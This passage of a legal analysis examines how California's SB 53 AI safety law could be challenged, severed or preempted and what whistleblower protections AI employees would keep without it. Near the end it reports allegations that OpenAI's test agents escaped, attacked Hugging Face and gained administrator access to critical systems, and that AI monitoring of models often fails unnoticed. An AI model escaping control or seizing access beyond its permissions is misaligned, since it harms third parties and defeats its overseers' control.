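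A cross-reference in the draft might fill the gap. Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under a federal civil service statute, which covers disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee could argue that the draft extends this category to all workers. A company would answer that the civil service statute protects only federal employees, so a private engineer cannot make a disclosure under it. The employee's reading would give the cross-reference more effect in a section written mainly for private workers, but employees should not have to risk their jobs on an uncertain reading.

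### Whether a call to Sacramento would count

The draft protects reports to "the Attorney General", meaning the U.S. Attorney General; other parts of the act refer to state attorneys general separately. But it also protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without requiring the agency to be federal, and the California Department of Justice is a law enforcement agency. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, by contrast, protects reports of corporate fraud to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". The omission of "Federal" from the draft supports reading it to include state agencies.

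A company could object that an AI violation means a breach of federal law, so Congress must have had federal agencies in mind. This is not very convincing, because the draft lets state attorneys general enforce some of its duties. It would make little sense to let California sue over a violation but not protect the employee who reported it to the state. Still, the employee would have to win that argument after losing the job, whereas SB 53 expressly names the California Attorney General.

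### Deadlines and remedies

Section 113's remedies are more definite than SB 53's. A successful employee would get reinstatement with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes attorney's fees. Someone earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for eight months would get $400,000 in double back pay alone. SB 53 has no comparable formula. Under Section 113, no contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the employee into arbitration before they sought relief.

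The federal procedure would be slower because an employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department, under rules that the draft borrows from the airline whistleblower law of 2000. The burdens of proof are essentially the same as in SB 53, but the airline law sets a 90-day deadline for complaints, which would apparently apply here. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The draft's longer time limits, three years from discovering the violation or six years from the violation itself, apply to that lawsuit, but it is unclear whether they also apply to the initial complaint.

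A researcher fired on March 1 would have until May 30 to complain. If they filed on the last day and the department did nothing, they could not go to federal court until late November. Under SB 53, they could ask a superior court for a temporary order the day after the firing.

Overlapping state and federal remedies matter because an employee who misses the federal deadline may still have a state claim, as Vera English did. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, section 113 does not expressly preserve state remedies. Under *English*, a federal remedy ordinarily does not displace state claims, even without such a provision. A developer would argue that section 121's ban on state laws shows an intent to displace them here, and that SB 53 lets employees bypass the Labor Department. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about the nuclear statute's procedures, but that statute had no neighboring clause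 about state AI laws. A savings clause for state whistleblower protections would settle the question.

The draft's three-year limit applies to the ban on state development laws and to the audit requirements, but not to section 113. If Congress let the ban and the audit requirements lapse, employees would keep their federal right to report violations, but that right would cover much less federal law. SB 53's duties on companies would become enforceable again, and a researcher would need California's law to report most cases in which a company failed to follow its own safety framework.

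## What a court ruling would strike and whom it would bind

A court that rules against SB 53 can only decline to apply the law in the case before it and order particular officials not to enforce it. The text stays in California's codes until the Legislature repeals it. An order that stops the Attorney General from enforcing the law may not affect a lawsuit by a safety researcher who lost a job after calling the Attorney General's hotline.

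### Blocked laws stay on the books

In *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* (2018), Jonathan Mitchell, a former solicitor general of Texas, named the mistaken belief that a court ruling deletes a statute. He notes that the framers of the Constitution considered and rejected giving judges a share in a veto over legislation. He compares a ruling against a statute to a president's instruction not to enforce one, which a later president can withdraw.

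For example, the Supreme Court held the District of Columbia's minimum wage law for women unconstitutional in 1923 and overruled that decision in 1937. Congress had never repealed the law, so officials began enforcing it again. *The Amazing Reappearing Statute* (2005) excerpts a later case in which a woman sued her employer for unpaid minimum wages. The employer's only defense was that the law did not exist. The trial court ruled for her, and an appeals court agreed in 1952.

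An older view treats an unconstitutional law as though it had never existed. Justice Stephen Field wrote in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) that such an act "confers no rights" and "imposes no duties", and *Courts Do Not Nullify Laws*, part of an old legal treatise, quotes him with approval. Fish (2016), in *Judicial Amendment of Statutes*, took a middle position, agreeing that only a legislature can change the words in the code but arguing that a statute's full text effectively includes the court opinions that modify it.

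*Prospective Overruling and the Revival of 'Unconstitutional' Statutes* (Treanor and Sperling, 1993) criticizes automatic revival. According to Mitchell, Treanor and Sperling would let courts keep blocking an old statute after the constitutional objection had gone if people had relied on the earlier ruling or a majority no longer wanted the statute. Mitchell replies that courts have no authority to block a valid law for those reasons.

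Mitchell is right that a court ruling formally leaves a statute's words in place, and even Fish accepts this. But the critics' worry about blocked laws coming back into force applies quite well to SB 53. If a court blocked the law in 2027 and another court allowed its enforcement ten years later, the threshold of 10^26 computing operations might cover many companies that the Legislature never had in mind. The Legislature could prevent this by amending or repealing the law in the meantime.

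### Temporary orders and final judgments

A developer would probably first ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case continues. It would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored one. The judge predicts the outcome at this stage, often with little evidence. A final judgment decides the preemption question and can include a permanent injunction.

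A court can lift even a permanent injunction. In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), the Supreme Court did so because it had changed its view of the Constitution, ending a twelve-year-old order that had stopped New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools.

A developer that stops complying during a temporary injunction therefore takes a risk. Suppose a judge blocks the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, a large developer skips five of them, and the Ninth Circuit then upholds the requirement. Mitchell argues that officials can then seek penalties for violations committed while the injunction was in force. The developer could owe up to $5 million, since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

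The Supreme Court has not settled whether a state can penalize a developer for violating a law while an injunction blocked it, if the law is later upheld. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a federal judge has no power to excuse anyone from a valid state law, while Justice Thurgood Marshall would have presumed that an injunction permanently protects conduct that occurs while it is in force. *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920) helps the developer. The Court said that a judge could permanently block penalties that had built up during a lawsuit over state-set prices, even if the company lost, provided it had reasonable grounds for suing.

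Mitchell adds that a company might claim it lacked fair warning. He thinks this defense is weak against civil penalties such as SB 53's, though courts require clearer warning from laws that regulate speech. A company probably couldn't avoid penalties by waiting for the deadline to sue to pass. Mitchell advises legislatures to pause the deadline for penalty claims during an injunction, and section 356 of California's Code of Civil Procedure already does this for lawsuits that an injunction prevents.

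A cautious developer would keep preparing the blocked reports so it could file them quickly if it lost. In Colorado, xAI avoided the problem because the state agreed not to pursue violations that occurred during the pause.

### The whole law or one application

A developer can bring a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, or an as-applied challenge, which attacks its use in particular circumstances. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) that a facial challenge succeeds only if the law would be invalid in every circumstance. Richard Fallon's *Facial Challenges, Saving Constructions, and Statutory Severability* shows that courts often don't follow this rule. Courts applying strict or intermediate scrutiny evaluate the statute itself, so a law that fails either test is usually invalid for everyone.

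*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made facial challenges under the First Amendment harder. Trade groups had challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate content. The lower courts had focused on the main feeds of services such as Facebook and YouTube, without determining whether the laws also covered direct messages, online marketplaces or payment apps. The Supreme Court set aside both appeals court decisions. It said that a court must identify everything a law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and block the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

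A developer bringing a First Amendment challenge to the entire transparency chapter would have to argue that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its ordinary requirements. That would be a serious obstacle, because those requirements include publishing a model's release date and supported languages and reporting a theft of model weights that results in a death.

A challenge to one duty has better prospects than a challenge to the whole law. Six weeks after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which concerned California's children's online safety law. The court kept the injunction against the required risk reports, which raised the same speech problem for every business, and against a few provisions that could not be separated from them. It lifted the injunction against the rest of the law and sent the case back for more analysis. SB 53's internal-use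 summaries are a natural target for the same kind of challenge.

An as-applied ruling would be narrower still. A court might excuse a developer from reporting an accident at a foreign laboratory that harmed nobody in California, but still require it to report accidents in San Francisco.

### California's severability test

Once a court finds part of a state law invalid, state law determines whether the rest survives, even in federal court. The California Supreme Court set out the test in *Calfarm Insurance Co. v. Deukmejian* (1989). The invalid part must be separable in three ways:

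- Grammatically: the court can remove a section, sentence, phrase or word without making the remainder incoherent.
- Functionally: the remainder is complete enough to operate by itself.
- Volitionally: the Legislature would have adopted the remainder if it had known that the other part would fail.

A severability clause like SB 53's creates a presumption that the rest of the law survives if part of it is struck, but a court can still find otherwise. In *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011), the state had passed one law dissolving local redevelopment agencies and another letting them survive if they made certain payments. The California Supreme Court struck the second law and kept the first, because the Legislature would have wanted the dissolution even without the payments.

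Walsh (2010), in *Partial Unconstitutionality*, calls severability doctrine "deeply flawed". Lindley, in *Remedial Limits, Constitutional Adjudications, and the Balance of Powers*, agrees with Mitchell that courts cannot nullify statutes and concludes that the doctrine needs re-examination. On that view, it is odd to ask what remains of a statute after a court deletes part of it, because courts never delete anything. California judges will nevertheless apply the three-part test, which gives fairly clear answers for most of SB 53.

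| What a court blocks | What probably stops working with it | What should continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | The OES channel for receiving them | All other duties and protections |
| The duty to have a framework | The penalty for breaking it; the rule against misleading statements about compliance; parts of the transparency report | Incident reports, basic product information, the whistleblower chapter |
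| Incident reports to OES | OES's review and yearly summary of them | The framework, the transparency report, the whistleblower chapter |
| All company duties in the transparency chapter | Some or all protection for reporting violations of the chapter | Protection for reporting danger |

### If only publication fails

The framework requirement is the hardest part of the transparency chapter to sever. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A court that objected only to compelled publication could strike the last few words and leave a duty to write a framework and follow it. The sentence would still make sense, and the Attorney General could obtain the document by subpoena, so the provision would pass the first two parts of the severability test.

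The Legislature's wishes are less clear. It named the chapter for transparency and justified it partly by the need for public trust, so it might not have wanted secret frameworks. But it also wanted developers to manage catastrophic risk, and a secret framework that binds a company serves that purpose better than no framework. A court that strikes the publication requirement should therefore probably keep the duty to follow a framework. Without publication, watchdog groups could no longer compare a company's conduct with its promises, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, so the state would depend much more on employees to report violations.

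If a court struck the entire duty to have a framework, part of the transparency report would become optional. Large developers must summarize in that report the risk assessments they conduct under their framework. A developer that kept its framework voluntarily would still have assessments to summarize, but one that abandoned it might have none.

### Whether the whistleblower chapter can stand alone

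The whistleblower chapter easily passes the grammatical test because it is in a different code. But it is vulnerable because it relies on definitions in section 22757.11 of the transparency chapter. If a court struck that section, an employer might argue that it is unclear which companies the retaliation ban covers.

The argument should fail because definitions do not compel anyone to speak and impose no burden by themselves, so a court would have no reason to block them. Even repealing the definitions might not matter. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the California Supreme Court held that a statute adopting specific provisions of another statute adopts them as they stand at that time, and their later repeal does not change the adopting statute.

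The whistleblower protections also pass the functional test. The Labor Code has its own definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident," so a court could hear a researcher's claim about a dangerous model without deciding whether the company owed the state a report. The remedies, including a temporary order during the case, do not depend on the transparency chapter either.

Protection for reporting violations of that chapter is less secure, because it may depend on whether a ruling erases a duty or only blocks its enforcement. Section 1107.1 covers an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the developer "has violated" the chapter. On Mitchell's view, a company that ignores a blocked duty still violates it, even though officials cannot penalize the company for now, so the employee's report would remain protected. On the *Norton* view, the company had no duty to violate,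 so the report might not be protected.

Mitchell's view should prevail while only a temporary injunction is in force, because no court will have made a final decision. It would be harder to defend if the U.S. Supreme Court held the duty unconstitutional, because a judge might doubt that the Legislature meant to protect reports about a duty the state could not impose.

The bill's history strongly suggests that the Legislature would have wanted the whistleblower chapter by itself. When the state Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025, the bill contained whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster but no transparency chapter. Senator Scott Wiener added the company duties in July. The Legislature's findings also list whistleblower protections and public information sharing as separate ways to increase transparency.

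An order blocking the transparency chapter "in its entirety" could still harm employees. That chapter exempts their reports from the California Public Records Act and contains the instruction to consider the risks before sharing those reports with other agencies. Without the exemption, a newspaper might request an employee's warning. California's lawyers could answer that another section of the records act already exempts complaints to the Attorney General, but they would do better to ask the judge to list the blocked provisions individually.

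### Which developers an injunction protects

States have sovereign immunity from most private suits, but *Ex parte Young* (1908) lets private parties instead sue the official who enforces an unconstitutional law. A developer would therefore sue Attorney General Rob Bonta, and probably the director of the Office of Emergency Services (OES). An injunction would bind them, their staff, and others who act together with them after receiving notice of it.

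A ruling against SB 53 would usually protect only the developer that sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed orders from three district judges that barred the government from enforcing an executive order on birthright citizenship against anyone in the country. The Court held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal judges in 1789. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if this incidentally helps others, but may not extend the injunction to others merely because they are in the same position. The case concerned federal officials, but the reasoning also applies to state officials, and one of the Court's main precedents involved officials in South Carolina.

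If xAI won an order against the internal-use summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to submit theirs. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy asks whether a statute still binds people who were not parties to the case that found it unconstitutional. After a trial judge's ruling, it clearly does in practice, because the ruling does not bind other judges.

Developers have some ways around this limit. There are few enough of them that they could easily sue together, though a class action would be harder because federal rules require a class too large for its members to join individually. A trade association could sue for its members, but the Court in *CASA* left open whether an order can protect members whom the complaint does not name. If the Ninth Circuit rules for one developer in a published opinion, federal trial judges in California must follow that opinion when another developer sues.

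### Why an employee's suit could continue

If a developer won an injunction against Attorney General Bonta, the order would stop all penalty cases against that developer under the transparency chapter, because only the Attorney General can bring them. But a fired researcher sues under the whistleblower chapter in their own name and for their own injury.

The Supreme Court's *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021) shows how little a federal court can do to stop such suits in advance. Texas had banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and left enforcement to private citizens, a design Mitchell helped create. Abortion providers asked a federal court to block the state's judges, court clerks and attorney general. All nine justices rejected the claim against the judge, and five rejected the claims against the clerk and the attorney general. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that even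 if the attorney general had some power to enforce the law, an order against him could not bind unnamed private people, because no court may "lawfully enjoin the world at large".

A fired researcher has a more conventional claim than the Texas plaintiffs, who did not need to have been injured. But the same limits on injunctions should apply, because the researcher is not Bonta's agent and usually would not have been a party to the developer's federal case. A federal statute also generally bars federal judges from halting state court lawsuits already under way.

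A developer would struggle to challenge the retaliation ban before firing anyone. It could not identify which employee might later sue, and in the Texas case the Court dismissed the only private defendant because he had sworn that he did not intend to sue the providers. The developer could try suing the Labor Commissioner, who handles many retaliation complaints in California, but an order against the Commissioner would not stop employees from going to court.

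The company would instead have to raise the Constitution as a defense in the employee's case. A state judge would decide the question anew and might find decisions of federal trial courts and the Ninth Circuit persuasive, but would be bound only by rulings on federal law from the U.S. Supreme Court and higher California courts. The employee could also relitigate points that Bonta had lost, because a judgment normally binds only the parties.

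Developers headquartered in California could rarely move an employee's suit to federal court. A constitutional defense is not enough for removal, and a company sued in its home state generally cannot rely on the rule for disputes between citizens of different states. A developer based elsewhere might succeed if the employee lived in California, but the federal judge would then have to follow Ninth Circuit precedent.

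Employee claims under California's Private Attorneys General Act are more exposed to an injunction than other employee claims. The Act lets workers seek civil penalties on the state's behalf for many Labor Code violations. Because the worker represents the state, a developer could plausibly argue that an order against state officials also covers the claim. This argument would not affect the employee's personal retaliation claim.

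### What OES may decide for itself

OES cannot stop accepting reports because it has concluded on its own that SB 53 is invalid. Article III, section 3.5 of the California Constitution bars an administrative agency from refusing to enforce a statute on the ground that it is unconstitutional, or that federal law prohibits its enforcement, until an appellate court has ruled so.

OES is part of the Governor's office and is almost certainly an administrative agency in this sense, so it would have to keep its reporting channels open and review developers' incident reports even if the President issued an executive order, the Justice Department sent a letter or the Commerce Department put SB 53 on its list. Even if Congress passed a statute that seemed to displace SB 53's reporting rules, OES would normally have to wait for an appellate decision before it stopped enforcing them.

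OES might argue that it would be following SB 53, not refusing to enforce it, if it stopped collecting reports, because the statute says it does not apply "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. No known decision addresses this argument, but it looks weak. OES would first have to decide that federal law preempts the reporting duty, and section 3.5 reserves that decision for appellate courts.

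A federal trial judge's order would still bind OES if the agency or its director were a defendant, because the federal Constitution overrides the state's. OES would have to stop enforcing the blocked duty against the developer that won, but section 3.5 would require it to keep enforcing that duty against other developers. An appellate ruling on a preliminary injunction might not lift that requirement, because a finding that SB 53 is probably unconstitutional may not count as a determination that it is unconstitutional. OES could reasonably keep enforcing the duty against the other developers until a final decision.

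Section 3.5 probably does not restrict the Attorney General in the same way. He is an elected constitutional officer, and he can decline to bring a penalty case without saying whether SB 53 is valid. Bonta could therefore agree to a pause like Colorado's for his own enforcement, but OES would find it harder to agree to stop collecting reports.

OES has one lawful way to accept a federal system without waiting for a court. Under section 22757.13(h), it may designate a federal substitute for incident reporting, and doing so would not require it to decide whether federal law preempts any part of SB 53.

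## What would still protect an AI employee without SB 53

If a court or Congress displaced all of SB 53, people who work for AI companies could still use several older whistleblower laws. Some cover more people than SB 53 and offer larger remedies. But most protect only people who report a suspected violation of law, and few laws prohibit building a dangerous model.

| Law | Who it covers | What they must report | To whom | Remedy |
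| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Almost any employee in California | A suspected violation of a law or regulation | Any government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000, attorney's fees |
| *Tameny* claim | Dismissed employees in California | Often a violation of a law that protects the public | No fixed list; internal complaints can count | Damages, including for distress and as punishment |
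| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Employees, contractors and consultants | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade secret claims, but no protection against dismissal |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Mainly employees of public companies | Suspected fraud on shareholders and related offenses | A federal agency, Congress or a superior | Reinstatement, back pay |
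| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A suspected securities violation | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, sometimes a reward |
| Federal contractor law | Employees of federal contractors | Violations related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement, certain managers | Reinstatement, back pay |

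### California's general whistleblower law

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, explains that the law covers both private and public employees. It therefore covers a software engineer who comes across a problem outside their own job, though SB 53 might not. Section 1102.5 can also treat a company as the employer of workers supplied by a labor contractor, but it does not cover genuinely independent contractors.

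The older law is broader in other ways. An employee can report to any government agency, including OES. The law also protects someone who refuses to take part in illegal activity, someone the company suspects of planning a report, and a whistleblower's relatives who work for the same employer. Like SB 53, it does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

SB 53's burden of proof comes from section 1102.6. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that the California Supreme Court confirmed this standard for section 1102.5 claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Lawson, a paint salesman, said PPG fired him after he reported an order to spoil slow-selling paint so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back. The court held that he had to show only that his report contributed to his firing, not that the company's stated reason was false.

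Employees can also ask for a temporary court order under sections 1102.61 and 1102.62, on terms much like SB 53's. Section 98.6 of the California Code (2024) may give them an advantage that SB 53 does not. It creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, which appears to include reports under section 1102.5 but not those under SB 53's separate chapter. According to the legal guide *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, an employee has one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner. Employees can also go directly to court, usually within three years.

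Section 1102.5 has two weaknesses for AI employees besides its focus on violations. It bans gag rules and policies but, unlike SB 53, does not mention contracts. Courts often refuse to enforce a contract that hides lawbreaking from the authorities, but an employee would have to rely on that case law. The section also does not apply when a company acts against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality. Test results for an unreleased model could easily be trade secrets, so a developer might say it fired the employee for the leak rather than the warning.

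The Attorney General's hotline would also remain. Under section 1102.7 of the California Labor Code, it takes calls about possible violations of law or of a company's fiduciary duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. The Attorney General must refer each call to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The section does not address confidentiality after that review. In 2015, according to the National Law Review, the office cited this provision when it refused a request for hotline records. Without SB 53, callers would still have some confidentiality, but it would be less certain than under SB 53's explicit exemption from the Public Records Act.

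### Dismissal against public policy

California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy. The claim is named after *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an oil company allegedly fired an employee for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. A successful plaintiff can recover damages for emotional distress and, in serious cases, punitive damages.

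*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) is closer to the position of an AI safety researcher. Green, an inspector at an aircraft parts maker, complained to his managers, but not to any government agency, that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue after he lost his job, because federal aviation safety regulations expressed a fundamental public policy.

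An AI researcher would need a similar source of policy in a constitution, statute or regulation. A general belief that a model is dangerous would not be enough. The researcher could try citing SB 53, since a displaced law stays in the codes and still records what the Legislature thought important. The developer would argue that this enforces the displaced law indirectly. That argument would be strong if Congress had barred states from enforcing such laws, but much weaker if a court had only blocked some reporting duties as compelled speech.

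### Trade secrets and investors

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly protects employees who disclose confidential test results. It gives them immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, such as the California Attorney General, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees. If an employer doesn't, it can't recover extra damages or attorney's fees when it sues that employee over trade secrets.

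The immunity does not stop a company from firing anyone or excuse breaking into files, and it may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The federal judge refused to dismiss the case early because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or how the employee would use them. A researcher is safer taking only what the report needs and consulting a lawyer first.

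Securities law protects employees who report that a company has deceived investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly covers public companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta. An employee must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, and the Act does not protect reports to the California Attorney General. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies and lets employees sue directly in federal court, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that they must have reported to the SEC before the retaliation.

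SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over agreements that required departing employees to give up whistleblower rewards. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, which they said required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

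These laws become more useful as AI companies sell shares to the public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an amended registration statement that Anthropic filed on November 10. The statement warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry can cover. An employee who knew that such a document concealed a serious safety failure could report securities fraud. But a company does not deceive its investors by honestly describing a danger, however large.

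### A false claim and a lawful danger

Suppose a large developer announces that its new model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, although its own tests showed that it can. An engineer outside the safety team sends the results to the Attorney General, and the company fires the engineer.

The engineer might not be a covered employee under SB 53, but section 1102.5 probably applies. California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law prohibit misleading the public about a product, so the engineer is alleging a violation of state law. The claim may also violate federal securities law if investors relied on it. The trade secret immunity would probably apply too, if the engineer sent the results in confidence and only to report the deception.

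Protection for an employee who reports a broken safety promise would be less certain. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex alleged that OpenAI had not followed its published framework, which OpenAI disputes. Without SB 53, failing to follow the framework would no longer be a violation in itself. To be protected, an employee would need reason to think the company had misled people, for example by continuing to advertise a safeguard it had stopped using.

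In a second case, a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen. The company has not lied and has followed its own framework, but it plans to keep using the model internally with weak security. The researcher warns the Attorney General and loses their job.

SB 53 protects this report if the researcher reasonably believes the danger is specific and substantial. Section 1102.5 may not protect it, because the researcher cannot easily name a law the company has broken. California law also protects reports of unsafe working conditions, but the Labor Commissioner's notice limits this protection to conditions in the employee's own workplace, which excludes a pathogen that someone might make in another city. The trade secret immunity also requires a suspected violation, so the company could try to sue the researcher for disclosing its test results.

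The researcher's best argument under section 1102.5 is that the company's conduct is unlawful even without SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair" as well as deceptive business practices, and California law prohibits public nuisances, including serious threats to public health. The researcher does not have to cite the right statute in the report. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a state appeals court let a prosecutor sue under section 1102.5 after he warned his superiors that a murder defendant was probably innocent, even though he had not expressly told them that continuing the case would be illegal. The researcher would still have to persuade a judge that it was reasonable to believe the conduct was illegal when no AI safety statute prohibited it.

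The federal contractor law could fill much of this gap. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even when nobody has broken a law, and several leading AI developers have federal contracts. Protected reports include those made to officials of the U.S. Justice Department "or other law enforcement agency", which could plausibly include the California Attorney General. But the law doesn't cover employers without a federal contract, subcontract or grant, and a company might argue that the danger must be connected to its federal work.

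### What New York and Illinois protect

New York's RAISE Act does not appear to contain employee protections, and it is unconfirmed whether Illinois's SB 315 does. Terms.Law (2026) describes SB 315 as an audit law and part of a series of increasingly strong state laws that Anthropic has supported.

Employees in New York and Illinois may need protections like SB 53's less than Californians do, because both states' general whistleblower laws protect people who report dangers as well as legal violations. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who reports an employer's activity that the employee reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and some independent contractors. Whistleblowers must usually try to notify the employer before going to a public agency. Illinois's Whistleblower Act has protected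 similar reports of danger since January 2025.

A researcher in San Francisco usually cannot use either law. California already protects state government employees who report conditions that may significantly threaten public health or safety. It could close most of the gap by amending section 1102.5 to give private employees the same kind of protection. The amendment would not need to mention AI, so it would be much harder to preempt than SB 53. It would also cover everyone SB 53's narrow definition leaves out.

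If Congress replaces SB 53's company duties with federal ones, section 1102.5 would also cover reports about violations of those duties, because it protects reports about violations of any federal statute. An employee could tell the California Attorney General about a missed federal audit without waiting for the Legislature to amend SB 53.

### The Attorney General's older powers

The Attorney General can investigate and sue AI companies without SB 53, as the suit against OpenAI shows. The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it deliberately removed their safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company days later. In another alleged incident, OpenAI's agents gained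 administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems.

The Unfair Competition Law applies to the allegedly misleading assurances and to unfair or unlawful practices generally, while public nuisance law applies to the danger. The office wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

Claims based on deception or nuisance could continue if SB 53 were preempted, because neither statute in the complaint's caption depends on it. But an unfair competition claim can borrow a duty from another law by treating a violation of that law as an unlawful business practice. The Institute for Law & AI expects California to enforce its training-data law, AB 2013, this way, because that law has no enforcement provision. A claim by the Attorney General that borrowed a duty from SB 53 would fail if that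 duty were preempted.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. But a court may find many violations in one misleading campaign, and 400 would match the SB 53 maximum. Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but unlike the Attorney General, they must show that they lost money or property. Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, brought an unfair competition complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies in November 2026.

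The nuisance claim is less predictable. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The state can argue that OpenAI also knew the risk it was creating. OpenAI could reply that the attack on Hugging Face harmed a particular company, and that the threats Barmann mentions to power grids and hospitals have not come true. No ruling on either claim is known. If the court accepts the nuisance theory, it will be much easier for employees to argue that a report about dangerous testing alleges a violation of law under section 1102.5.

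Without SB 53, the Attorney General would mainly lose information. He could still issue subpoenas, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or restrain them through prompts. Outsiders have few ways to learn when that monitoring fails. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who gives investigators such information and reasonably believes it discloses a violation. The state's complaint would help an OpenAI employee show that this belief was reasonable.

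The Attorney General has another source of authority over OpenAI because a nonprofit foundation controls its business. In 2025 he cleared the company's restructuring after it signed a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, says the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release.

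That agreement would probably outlast SB 53, since OpenAI accepted its terms and courts often treat a company's own promises differently from duties a state imposes. But it gives the state no similar control over Anthropic or Google. An employee who reported only a breach of the agreement might also lack protection under section 1102.5, because breaking an agreement with the state does not necessarily violate a statute or regulation. The employee would be safer if the report also alleged that OpenAI had misled the Attorney General or the public.

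### Whether general laws would survive preemption

Generally applicable laws usually survive preemption clauses because Congress tends to target rules about a particular industry rather than duties that every business owes. Several of the federal AI proposals expressly preserve such laws. Both parties have reason to want them preserved. According to Barmann, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

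*Altria Group v. Good* (2008) shows how a general law can survive preemption even without an express exception. A federal statute barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. Smokers sued under Maine's unfair trade practices law, claiming Altria had deceived them about "light" cigarettes. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because Maine's rule rested on every seller's duty not to deceive. California could make the same argument about a false claim that an AI model is safe.

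Federal law can preempt even general state laws. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, state attorneys general wanted to use ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this use and rejected the argument that it could preempt only laws written specifically for airlines.

A developer would make a similar argument against the nuisance claim. A court order requiring OpenAI to test unreleased models only with certain safeguards would control AI development as directly as a statute could. The 2025 House moratorium's ban on "otherwise regulating" AI models would have made this argument plausible, although California could have cited the moratorium's exemption for laws that treat AI like comparable technology. The June 2026 draft was safer for the state because it covered only laws "specifically regulating" development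 and expressly preserved general laws. Under either wording, a deception claim is safer than a nuisance claim because a company can comply by telling the truth, without changing how it builds the model.

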